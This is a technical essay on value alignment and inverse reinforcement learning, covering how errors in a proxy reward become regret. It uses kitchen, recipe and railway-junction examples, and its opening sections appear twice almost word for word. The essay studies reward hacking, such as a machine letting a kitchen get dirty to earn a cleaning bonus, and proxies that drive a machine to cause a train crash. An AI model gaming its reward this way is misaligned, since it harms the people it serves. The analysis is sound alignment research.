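# Value alignment when the human and the machine have different action spaces and computational limits

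## The problem and the concepts it needs

Value alignment is the problem of building machines that act on what people want. In the simplest version, one machine acts for one human. At first the machine doesn't know what the human wants, and nobody can give it a complete description, so it has to learn by watching what the human does or by asking. Asking has limits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, points out in an interview with Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, that people often don't know what they want, and that a request is only evidence of the wish behind it.

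People make this kind of inference about each other all the time. A guest who sees the host's shoes lined up by the door takes off his own. The inference works because guest and host are alike. Both could have kept their shoes on, and neither needed more than a second to decide.

A machine that learns from a human's choices may infer the wrong objective and then pursue it. The two have different possible actions, so the human chose among actions the machine may be unable to take, and the machine will face options that no human ever had. They also differ in computing power. The human decided with limited time, memory and attention, while the machine may be able to compare thousands of plans, or may have to act before it has compared two.

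### The 2015 proposal

In 2015 Russell brought these difficulties together in a research proposal. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, reproduces his abstract on its grant page, *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, and gives a recommended amount of $342,727. The first two of the abstract's four aims are a mathematical framework for questions of value alignment and methods, with experiments, for aligning a machine's values with a human's.

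The third aim is to understand how three quantities depend on each other: how well the machine's objective matches the human's, how good the machine is at making decisions, and how much the human stands to lose. Russell treats them together because improving the machine's decisions does more good when its objective is right, but may make things worse when it is wrong. So one cannot judge how bad an error in the objective is without also knowing what the machine can do.

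The fourth aim concerns human and machine computational limits. Human limits affect what people's behaviour shows about their values. For example, the fact that nobody has cured cancer doesn't show that nobody cares about it. Machine limits force a trade-off between deliberating longer and acting sooner. For this part, Russell proposed to draw on metareasoning, which is reasoning about what to think about and when to stop, and bounded optimality, which is doing as well as any program could on the same hardware.

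The technical core was to be a cooperative game in which the human and the machine can have different actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell (2016), developed the game a year later, with the institute among its funders. This kind of game is now usually called an assistance game.

Like Russell, Owain Evans was concerned with the human side. His project in the same grant round was about inferring preferences from people who plan badly, procrastinate and act on impulse. He objected that existing algorithms treated humans as optimal planners. The round funded 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

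### One kitchen, two actions

Take an invented household with a loud dishwasher. On any given morning the family finds the kitchen either clean or dirty; these are the two *states*. Each evening there are two *actions*, to run the dishwasher or to leave it off. The *dynamics* are the rule for what follows: after a run the kitchen is clean the next morning, and otherwise it is dirty. (In general the dynamics give probabilities. A dishwasher that sometimes jams would give a clean kitchen nine times in ten, say.)

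A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "run it every evening" or "run it only after a dirty morning". A *reward function* assigns numbers to states and actions. Suppose this family would give a clean morning 2 points and subtract 1 point for a noisy evening. This reward function is the *true objective*, meaning the one that expresses what the human wants.

Rewards arrive over time, and a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later ones count. A point tomorrow is worth γ points today, a point the day after γ², and so on. The *value* of a policy π is the expected sum of its discounted rewards:

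V(π) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Start on a day when the morning was dirty, with γ = 0.9. Running the dishwasher every evening costs 1 point today and then earns 2 − 1 = 1 point every day after, which comes to −1 + 9 = 8. Running it only after dirty mornings sounds sensible and saves half the noise, but the kitchen is then dirty every other day and the value is about 4.2. Never running it is worth 0. The first of these is the best policy there is, and *regret* measures how far any other falls short of it:

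regret(π) = V(π*) − V(π)

Here π* is the best available policy, and both values are calculated under the true objective. The every-other-day policy has a regret of about 3.8. If the machine is given a *proxy objective*, a reward function that it optimises in place of the true one, and this proxy counts only the noise, it never runs the dishwasher. That policy is optimal under the proxy but has a regret of 8.

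The best choice depends on the discount factor γ as well as the rewards. A run subtracts 1 point tonight and adds 2γ points for tomorrow, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above one half. A family with γ = 0.4 would leave the dishes where they are, even if it liked a clean kitchen as much as this family does.

The *action value* Q(a) is the value of taking action a now and following the best policy afterwards. After a dirty morning, running the dishwasher has Q = 8 and leaving it off has Q = 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Leaving it off for one evening therefore reduces the value by only 0.8.

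### From behaviour back to rewards

Reinforcement learning methods start from a reward function and search for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed this problem, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for it.

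Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for learning the human's reward function rather than just copying the human's behaviour, because the reward function transfers. A machine that knows the rewards can compute a new policy when the environment changes, instead of being stuck with one it has memorised. The case for learning rewards is even stronger when the machine's actions differ from the human's. A machine without hands cannot copy a human washing up by hand, but it can still benefit from knowing that the human likes clean kitchens.

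Ng and Russell assumed that the observed person acts optimally. A reward function then fits the behaviour if, in every state, the observed action is worth at least as much as each alternative. For a person who always takes the same action a₁, the condition (as The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an explainer from 2018, sets it out) reads

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

R lists the reward for each state. P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving from state to state under a₁ and under a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if the person always takes a₁, so the whole line compares the expected value of the next state under a₁ with that under a.

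The kitchen example has a penalty on an action as well as a reward on a state, but the same reasoning gives a single inequality. If a clean morning is worth c and the noise carries a penalty k, running the dishwasher every evening is optimal whenever 0.9c ≥ k. The true pair, c = 2 and k = 1, satisfies this inequality. So do c = 200 with k = 1, and c = k = 0, which describes a person who cares about nothing and for whom any behaviour is optimal.

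Ng and Russell knew that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour, and called this degeneracy. To choose one, they used rules of thumb, preferring reward functions that make the observed action much better than the next-best action and that keep rewards small. These preferences make the problem solvable by linear programming, but they aren't evidence about the person, so a machine that relies on them is partly guessing.

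The method has nevertheless been applied at large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a route-preference model that Barnes and colleagues fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model has 360 million parameters and improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent. As far as Rawat and Rust know, it is the largest published real-world application of the method. Evans had used route choice in 2015 as an example to attack the optimality assumption, since people can't compare as many paths as the software can and often choose worse ones.

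Taken literally, the assumption means that a single human mistake can permanently mislead the machine. Suppose the human in the kitchen is tired one evening and goes to bed without running the dishwasher. Under c = 2 and k = 1, an optimal person never does that, so the machine must rule out the true objective, and nothing it observes on later evenings can restore it.

### Allowing for mistakes

The usual repair is to assume that people mostly choose well and sometimes don't. A *Boltzmann-rational* person picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

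P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. After a dirty morning the two action values are 8 and 7.2. With β = 0.5 the human runs the dishwasher on 60 percent of such evenings, and with β = 5 on 98 percent. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones: if leaving the dishes cost 4 points rather than 0.8, even the human with β = 0.5 would run the machine 88 percent of the time.

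According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most current inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume optimal behaviour, Boltzmann-rational behaviour, or a close variant of Boltzmann rationality that also favours randomness in the policy. The meaning of the Boltzmann formula therefore matters a good deal, and it has more than one interpretation.

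In machine learning, the randomness usually represents error. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who study sequences of choices derived the same probabilities by assuming that the decision-maker always chooses correctly but sees things the observer does not. The machine should act differently under the two interpretations. If the human left the dishwasher off by mistake, the machine should run it, but if the human left it off because a baby was asleep above the kitchen, the machine should leave it off too.

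The Boltzmann formula can also be derived from limits on thinking. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a result of Ortega and Braun about an agent that begins indifferent between its actions and has a fixed budget of effort for finding out which are good. The best such an agent can do is follow the Boltzmann formula, with β as the budget. This gives the formula some support, but I would not rely on it too heavily for real people, because with a single fixed β, the odds of a mistake depend only on how much worse the mistaken action is, not on how difficult the decision was to think through.

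## The problem and the concepts it needs

Value alignment is the problem of building machines that act on what people want. In the simplest version, one machine acts for one human. The machine starts out not knowing what the human wants, and nobody can give it a complete description, so it has to learn by watching what the human does or by asking. Asking has limits. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, reports the view of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, that people find it hard to know what they want, and that a request is evidence of the real wish but not proof of it.

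People make this kind of inference about each other all the time. A guest who sees the host's shoes by the door takes off his own. The inference works because guest and host are so alike. Both could have kept their shoes on, and neither needed more than a second to think about it.

A machine that learns a human's objective from the human's choices may learn the wrong one and then pursue it, because the two differ in their possible actions and computing power. The human chose among actions that the machine may be unable to take, and the machine will face options that no human ever had. The human also decided with limited time, memory and attention, while the machine may be able to compare thousands of plans or may have to act before it has compared two.

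### The 2015 proposal

In 2015 Russell brought these difficulties together in a research proposal. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, reproduces his abstract on its grant page, *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, and lists a recommended amount of $342,727. The first two of the abstract's four aims are a mathematical framework for questions of value alignment and methods, with experiments, for bringing a machine's values into line with a human's.

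The third aim is to understand how three quantities depend on each other: how well the machine's objective matches the human's, how good the machine is at making decisions, and how much the human stands to lose. Russell treats them together because better decision-making can do a great deal of good when the objective is right, but may make things worse when it is wrong. So we cannot judge how bad an error in the objective is without knowing what the machine can do.

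The fourth aim concerns the computational limits of both humans and machines. Human limits affect what we can infer from people's behaviour. For example, the fact that nobody has cured cancer doesn't show that nobody cares about it. Machine limits force a trade-off between deliberating longer and acting sooner. For this aim, Russell proposed to draw on metareasoning (reasoning about what to think about and when to stop) and bounded optimality (doing as well as any program could on the same hardware).

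The planned technical core was a cooperative game in which the human and the machine can have different actions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016) worked out this game, also called an assistance game, a year later in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The institute helped fund the work.

Owain Evans, like Russell, worried about the human side. Both had projects in the same grant round, which picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Evans's project was on inferring preferences from people who plan badly, procrastinate and act on impulse. He objected that existing algorithms treated humans as optimal planners. Understanding this objection requires some terms.

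### One kitchen, two actions

Take an invented household with a loud dishwasher. On any given morning the family finds the kitchen either clean or dirty; these are the two *states*. Each evening there are two *actions*, to run the dishwasher or to leave it off. The *dynamics* are the rule for what follows: after a run the kitchen is clean the next morning, and otherwise it is dirty. (In general the dynamics give probabilities. A dishwasher that sometimes jams would give a clean kitchen nine times in ten, say.)

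A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "run it every evening" or "run it only after a dirty morning". A *reward function* assigns numbers to states and actions. Suppose this family would give a clean morning 2 points and subtract 1 point for a noisy evening. The reward function that expresses what the human wants, as this one does, is called the *true objective*.

Rewards arrive over time, and a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later ones count. A point tomorrow is worth γ points today, a point the day after γ², and so on. The *value* of a policy π is the expected sum of its discounted rewards:

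V(π) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Start on a day when the morning was dirty, with γ = 0.9. Running the dishwasher every evening costs 1 point today and then earns 2 − 1 = 1 point every day after, which comes to −1 + 9 = 8. Running it only after dirty mornings sounds sensible and saves half the noise, but the kitchen is then dirty every other day and the value is about 4.2. Never running it is worth 0. Running it every evening is the best policy there is, and *regret* measures how far any other falls short of the best:

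regret(π) = V(π*) − V(π)

Here π* is the best available policy, and both values are calculated using the true objective. The every-other-day policy has a regret of about 3.8. A *proxy objective* is a reward function that the machine optimises in place of the true one. If the proxy counts only the noise, the machine never runs the dishwasher, gets a perfect score on the proxy, and has a regret of 8.

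The discount factor matters as much as the rewards. A run loses 1 point tonight and gains 2 points tomorrow, which are worth 2γ tonight, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above one half. A family with the same rewards but γ = 0.4 would leave the dishes where they are.

The *action value* Q(a) is the value of taking action a now and following the best policy afterwards. After a dirty morning, running the dishwasher has Q = 8 and leaving it off has Q = 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so leaving it off for one evening reduces the value by only 0.8.

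### From behaviour back to rewards

Reinforcement learning methods start from a reward function and search for a good policy by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and searches for the reward function. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

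Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that learning the human's reward function is more useful than copying the human's behaviour, because the reward function transfers. A machine that knows the rewards can compute a new policy when the environment changes, which a machine that has only memorised the old policy cannot do. The argument is stronger when the machine's actions differ from the human's. A machine without hands cannot copy a human who washes up by hand, but it can still benefit from knowing that the human likes a clean kitchen.

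Ng and Russell assumed that the observed person acts optimally. A reward function then fits the behaviour if, in every state, the observed action is worth at least as much as each alternative. For a person who always takes the same action a₁, the condition (as The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an explainer from 2018, sets it out) reads

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

R lists the reward for each state. P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving from state to state under a₁ and under a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state if the person always takes a₁, so the whole line compares the values of the states that a₁ and a lead to.

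The kitchen example has a penalty on an action as well as a reward on a state, but the same reasoning reduces to one inequality. Let c be the value of a clean morning and k the penalty for the noise. Somebody who runs the dishwasher every evening is acting optimally whenever 0.9c ≥ k. The true values, c = 2 and k = 1, satisfy this inequality, but so do c = 200 and k = 1, and so do c = k = 0, which describe a person who cares about nothing and for whom any behaviour is optimal.

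A large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. They used rules of thumb to choose one, preferring reward functions that make the observed action much better than the next-best action and keep the rewards small. Linear programming can then find such a function efficiently. But the rules of thumb contain no information about the person, so a machine that relies on them is partly guessing.

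The method has nevertheless been used at large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a route-preference model with 360 million parameters, which Barnes and colleagues fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent and is, as far as Rawat and Rust know, the largest published real-world application of the method. In his summary for the Future of Life Institute, Evans also used route choice to argue against the assumption that people choose optimally, since they can't compare as many paths as the software can and often choose worse ones.

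Taken literally, the assumption can make the machine's inference fail after a single human mistake. Suppose the human in the kitchen is tired one evening and goes to bed without running the dishwasher. An optimal person would never do that under c = 2 and k = 1, so the machine has to rule out the true objective, and no later observations can restore it.

### Allowing for mistakes

The usual repair is to assume that people mostly choose well and sometimes don't. A *Boltzmann-rational* person picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

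P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. After a dirty morning the two action values are 8 and 7.2. With β = 0.5 the human runs the dishwasher on 60 percent of such evenings, and with β = 5 on 98 percent. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones: if leaving the dishes cost 4 points rather than 0.8, even the human with β = 0.5 would run the dishwasher 88 percent of the time.

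According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most current algorithms assume optimal behaviour, Boltzmann-rational behaviour or a close variant of it. The meaning of the Boltzmann formula therefore matters a good deal, and the formula has more than one interpretation.

In machine learning, the randomness usually represents human error. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who study sequences of choices derived the same probabilities by assuming that the decision-maker always chooses correctly but sees things the observer does not, such as a baby asleep above the kitchen. Although the probabilities are the same, the machine should run the dishwasher if the human made a mistake and leave it off if there was a baby.

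The Boltzmann formula can also be derived from limits on thinking. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a result of Ortega and Braun about an agent that begins indifferent between its actions and has a fixed amount of effort for finding out which are good. The best such an agent can do is follow the formula, with β as the amount of effort. This gives the formula some support, but probably not much as a model of real people. With a single fixed β, the odds of a mistake depend only on how much value the mistake loses, not on how hard the decision was to think through.

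### From a choice to a belief

If the human is Boltzmann-rational, no single evening rules anything out, and the machine can spread its belief over many reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir do this with Bayes' rule:

P(R | choice) ∝ P(choice | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the machine's belief in the reward function R before it sees the choice, and P(choice | R) comes from the Boltzmann formula. The machine multiplies the two for each R, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The rescaled values are its new belief.

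Suppose that, in the kitchen, the machine assigns a 50 percent probability to the human caring about clean mornings (c = 2, k = 1) and 50 percent to the human not caring (c = 0, k = 1). One evening the human leaves the dishwasher off.

| β that the machine assumes | Chance of this if the human cares | Chance of this if not | New belief that the human cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 62% | 39% |
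| 5 | 2% | 99% | 2% |

A machine that assumes the human is very reliable becomes nearly certain after one evening that the human doesn't care about a clean kitchen. With β = 0.5, three such evenings in a row would only lower its belief that the human does care to 21 percent.

To combine the evidence from several evenings, Ramachandran and Amir multiply the evenings' probabilities. To do this, they assume that the human is pursuing the reward rather than experimenting, and that the human's policy stays the same over time. Neither assumption holds for someone who is still learning how the dishwasher works.

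Ramachandran and Amir prove that when a machine's belief is split between reward functions, the policy with the lowest expected regret (which they call policy loss) is the one that is optimal for the average of those functions, weighted by belief. If the machine is 50 percent sure that the human cares, a clean morning is worth 1 point on average. A run then brings 0.9 points but uses up 1, so the machine should leave the dishwasher off. If it had seen the human run the dishwasher once, with β = 0.5, its belief that the human cares would be 61 percent, a clean morning would be worth 1.23 points on average, and a run would bring slightly more than it uses up. The result applies to a machine that has finished learning, and one that can still ask the human might do better by asking.

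Ramachandran and Amir tested the approach on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of flawed demonstrator, one that had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. The test was mild because both demonstrators were programs and their flaws were deliberately small.

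Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulated navigation task to study how reliable the machine should assume the human to be. A simulated human steered across a grid while the machine watched, and then the machine steered. They varied a parameter that plays the same role as β, and the machine's regret was lowest at intermediate values. At the lowest setting, the machine treats the human's moves as random and learns nothing from them. The machine expects only perfect routes at the highest setting, and because many different reward functions share the same perfect route, the human cannot show which one is right.

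## How an error in the objective becomes a loss

Suppose the machine has finished learning and always finds the policy that scores highest on its proxy objective, but that objective is slightly wrong. How much the human loses depends on what "slightly wrong" means.

The numerical distance between two reward functions, the most obvious measure of error, doesn't reliably predict regret. In the kitchen, a clean morning is worth 2 points and the noise subtracts 1. A proxy that gives 200 points for a clean morning is far from the true reward but still leads to the right policy. A proxy that gives 1.1 points is much closer, but 0.9 × 1.1 is less than the 1 point subtracted for noise, so the machine never runs the dishwasher and the regret is 8. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case. If one copy of a reward function is multiplied by a tiny positive number and another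 by the negative of that number, the two results can be arbitrarily close and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

Another measure is agreement on which policies are best. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021), which looks for ways to test whether a machine is aligned, calls a machine exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward function is also optimal under the human's. Requiring this of every optimal policy rules out a reward function of all zeros, under which any behaviour is optimal. The proxy with 200 points meets this definition.

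Even when the user and the machine agree on the best policy, they may disagree once the available options change. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a machine that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is reachable, the machine goes to A and nobody notices the error. If A becomes unreachable, the machine goes to C, the user's last choice.

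Brown and colleagues use regret to define approximate alignment. A machine is aligned to within some margin if its regret is no larger than that margin from any starting state. Calculating regret requires the true objective and the machine's final policy, so it would be more useful to predict regret from the size of the error in the rewards.

### A reassuring bound

This is possible if the error is small everywhere. Suppose the proxy reward and the true reward differ by at most ε at every step, whatever the machine does. Then the value of any policy under one objective differs from its value under the other by at most

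ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

Write V for value under the true objective and V̂ for value under the proxy. Let π* be the truly best policy and π̂ the one the machine picks. Then

V(π*) ≤ V̂(π*) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ V̂(π̂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ V(π̂) + 2ε/(1 − γ).

The first and last steps each switch between the objectives, which adds at most ε/(1 − γ) per step. The middle step holds because the machine picked π̂ to maximize proxy value. So regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

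If ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the most that any policy can earn is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the regret is at most 2. If the machine looks further ahead, with γ = 0.999, the maximum total rises to 1,000 and the regret bound to 20, so the bound is still 2% of the maximum.

The loss can be this large. If one policy earns 0.51 at every step and another earns 0.49, but the proxy assigns 0.50 to both, the machine may pick the worse one and lose 0.02 per step, or 2 over 100 steps. The loss can't be larger, no matter how many options the machine has or how well it searches them.

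### Small on average is not small everywhere

However, "at every step" includes situations that nobody has examined. A machine that learns its objective by fitting it to data keeps the error small on average over those data, but this doesn't guarantee a small error in any particular state.

Suppose an environment has 10,000 states, and the true reward is 0.9 in the best states and 0 in the worst. The proxy is exactly right in 9,999 of them, but it gives one of the worst states a reward of 1, so its average error is 0.0001. If the machine can get to that state and stay there, it will, and with γ = 0.99 it loses about 90 points, which is everything it could have earned. The bound still holds, but it only limits the regret to 200 because the largest error is 1.

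The same problem comes up in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, in which developers fit a reward function to people's judgments and then optimise the model's policy against it. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the resulting error using the reward function's error on its training data and a coefficient for how far the optimised policy has moved from those data. The coefficient amplifies the error when the policy produces outputs that are rare in the data.

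*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that when researchers score a learned reward function, errors on outputs with high learned rewards should count exponentially more than errors elsewhere, because optimisation shifts the policy towards those outputs. The usual regression measures don't weight errors this way.

The amplification result also assumes that the policy never does anything that had zero probability in the training data. This assumption can easily fail if the data come from human behaviour and the machine has actions that humans lack, and then accuracy on the human data does not limit the loss.

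### Why overestimates do the damage

Errors of the same size can have very different effects. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, study machines that must choose a policy using only the data they already have, but their first theorem applies to any choice from any set of options.

Let f(x) be the true value of an option x, and f̂(x) its value according to the proxy. Let x* be the truly best option and x̂ the one the machine picks. The regret splits into three parts:

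f(x*) − f(x̂) = [f(x*) − f̂(x*)] + [f̂(x*) − f̂(x̂)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)].

The middle part is never positive, because x̂ has the highest proxy value. That leaves the underestimate at the best option and the overestimate at the option the machine picks. Nobody knows in advance which option that will be, so a guarantee has to allow for the largest overestimate anywhere:

regret ≤ [f(x*) − f̂(x*)] + max over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)].

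(If the options are policies and the rewards are off by at most ε per step, each term is at most ε/(1 − γ), which gives the earlier bound again.)

An underestimate therefore causes a loss only if it affects the best option, while an overestimate of any other option can cause one. Suppose a machine scores 1,000 recipes on a scale from 0 to 10, and the best one deserves a 9. If the machine scores that recipe correctly and 998 others 5 points too low, the human loses nothing. If it also gives a 10 to the remaining recipe, which deserves a 1, it cooks that recipe and the regret is 8. The average error comes almost entirely from the 998 harmless mistakes, so an engineer trying to reduce the average would probably focus on those.

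The full theorem slightly relaxes the condition on underestimates, but not on overestimates. Underestimates are acceptable as long as the proxy scores some nearly best option about right.

Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks usually come close to this worst case. There are a great many bad policies and only a few good ones, and the data contain little information about most of them. The machine will overestimate some policies by chance, so the one it picks is likely to be bad. They note that researchers have often seen overestimation accompany poor performance on reinforcement learning benchmarks.

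Their remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty from each policy's estimated value that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. At full strength, the penalty removes the largest-overestimate term from their bound, so the data only need to cover one good policy well, instead of all policies. But the machine then undervalues anything unfamiliar, including things the human would like. Pessimism also only helps if the machine can tell where its estimates are unreliable, which is hard when it is estimating what a human wants.

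### Errors that cost nothing

Some changes to a reward function are harmless at any size. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is one. Another is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward for going from s to s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The machine gains the potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of each state it leaves. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. This term is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

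Suppose a clean morning in the kitchen has a potential of 5 and a dirty one has a potential of 0, with γ = 0.9. Cleaning a dirty kitchen then earns an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, keeping it clean loses half a point a day, and letting it get dirty again loses 5. Running the dishwasher every evening from a dirty start earns the 4.5 points and then loses half a point every day after. With discounting, those losses also total 4.5, so the policy is still worth 8. All the other policies keep their values too.

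The penalty for letting the kitchen get dirty is essential. Suppose the proxy adds 4.5 points whenever a dirty kitchen becomes clean but subtracts nothing when a clean one gets dirty. Under this proxy, running the dishwasher every evening is worth 12.5, and running it only after dirty mornings is worth about 27.9. The machine will therefore let the kitchen get dirty every other day to collect the bonus for cleaning it.

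A less obvious harmless change shifts reward between the possible outcomes of the same action without changing their average. If the dishwasher jams one time in ten, adding 1 point for a successful run and subtracting 9 for a jam leaves the average reward unchanged. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by positive scaling, potential shaping and this kind of redistribution. The redistribution is harmless only while the environment's dynamics, here the odds of a jam, stay the same.

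A good measure of distance between reward functions should ignore harmless changes. Gleave and colleagues designed one called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first puts each reward function into a standard form in which any shaping cancels out. Then it takes the correlation ρ between the two over some chosen distribution of transitions, and the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

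This runs from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for perfectly opposed ones. Correlation ignores positive scaling automatically.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ).

‖R‖ is the size of the true reward function. K measures how much more likely some transition is under the two optimal policies than under the chosen distribution. With 100 states, 4 actions and a uniform distribution, K can reach 100² × 4 = 40,000. If γ = 0.99 and ‖R‖ = 1, the bound on regret then falls below 100 only when the distance is below about two millionths. EPIC averages over transitions, so it has the same weakness as any other average error.

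Skalse and colleagues developed an alternative family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which account for the environment's dynamics and cancel redistribution as well as shaping and scale. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues also prove that STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst achievable values. The lower bound means that if the distance is large, there is some pair of policies for which following the proxy's preference causes a large loss. EPIC has no such lower bound because it ignores the dynamics. In an environment where actions make no difference, every proxy has zero regret, however large its EPIC distance.

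To test the distances, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret. A comparable STARC distance reached 0.856, and using a different norm raised this to 0.873. However, the sizes of the distances can be hard to estimate. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of itself was about 0.9, although the true distance was 0. The estimates still put five reward functions in the expected order.

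Both distances require the true reward function to compare the proxy with. Researchers have that function in a benchmark but, as Gleave and colleagues acknowledge, they rarely have it anywhere else.

### How little error is enough for disaster

In practice, developers can only test whether a proxy agrees with human judgments on most cases. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how strict such a test must be to exclude the worst outcomes.

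Cross and colleagues' simplest model has a finite set X of possible states of the world. The human and the machine each give every state a value between 0 and 1. The machine passes the test if its values differ from the human's in at most a share δ of the states. It then optimises the world for its own values, with increasing power. Cross and colleagues call the machine's values *catastrophic* if, as its power grows without limit, the expected value to the human falls to that of the worst state, whatever the starting conditions and method of optimisation.

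The theorem covers any human who doesn't value all states equally and considers none of them perfect (worth exactly 1). For such a human, catastrophic values that pass the test exist if and only if δ ≥ 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. If δ is below 1/|X|, a machine that passes can't disagree with the human about any state, so its values must equal the human's. If δ is at least 1/|X|, one disagreement is allowed. A machine can then copy the human's values except for assigning 1 to the worst state, and it will aim for that state above all others.

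Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| What the trains do | Value to the human | Value to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The machine's objective matches the human's in three of the four states, but the machine will still cause a crash. Each extra switch doubles the number of states, so 20 switches give 1,048,576 states, and a machine whose objective matched the human's in all but one could still be catastrophic.

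Humans who consider more states perfect are a little safer. If a human considers some states perfect, and their values take at least three different levels, the threshold rises to the number of perfect states plus one, divided by |X|. This is because a catastrophic proxy must undervalue every perfect state and overvalue the worst one.

When the states form a continuum, no test of this kind is strict enough to rule out every catastrophic proxy. Cross and colleagues consider tests that require the two sets of values to be within a chosen tolerance of each other on any chosen share of the states short of all of them. Some catastrophic proxy always passes, because its values can spike at the worst state, and the spike can be thin enough to fit within the share of states where the test doesn't require closeness. The reassuring bound required the same closeness at every state.

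A machine can care about all the right things and still choose badly for the human. In another model, the value the machine assigns to an outcome increases with every attribute the human cares about, but the machine may weigh those attributes differently. A restaurant machine that values both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served might give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. No other option would be better on one attribute without being worse on another, but the human could still hate the one it chose.

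These results all concern which proxies can exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their spiked proxy isn't natural and that they haven't shown how likely training is to produce anything like it. Among proxies that pass a strict test, they expect the most natural ones to be well aligned.

A rough calculation supports their caution. Suppose a single error gives a random state of the railway junction a random value between 0 and 1. The machine will rank the crash highest only if the error falls on the crash state, which has a 1 in 4 chance, and the value is above 0.9, which has a 1 in 10 chance. The chance of both is 1 in 40.

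If a proxy gives random values to a randomly chosen 1 percent of a million states, some of those 10,000 values will almost certainly be very close to 1. If no state's true value is above 0.9, the machine will choose one of these errors. The chosen state will be random by the human's standards, so it probably won't be the worst, though a random state is bad enough when most states are bad. A proxy will reliably lead to something terrible only if its errors systematically favour bad states.

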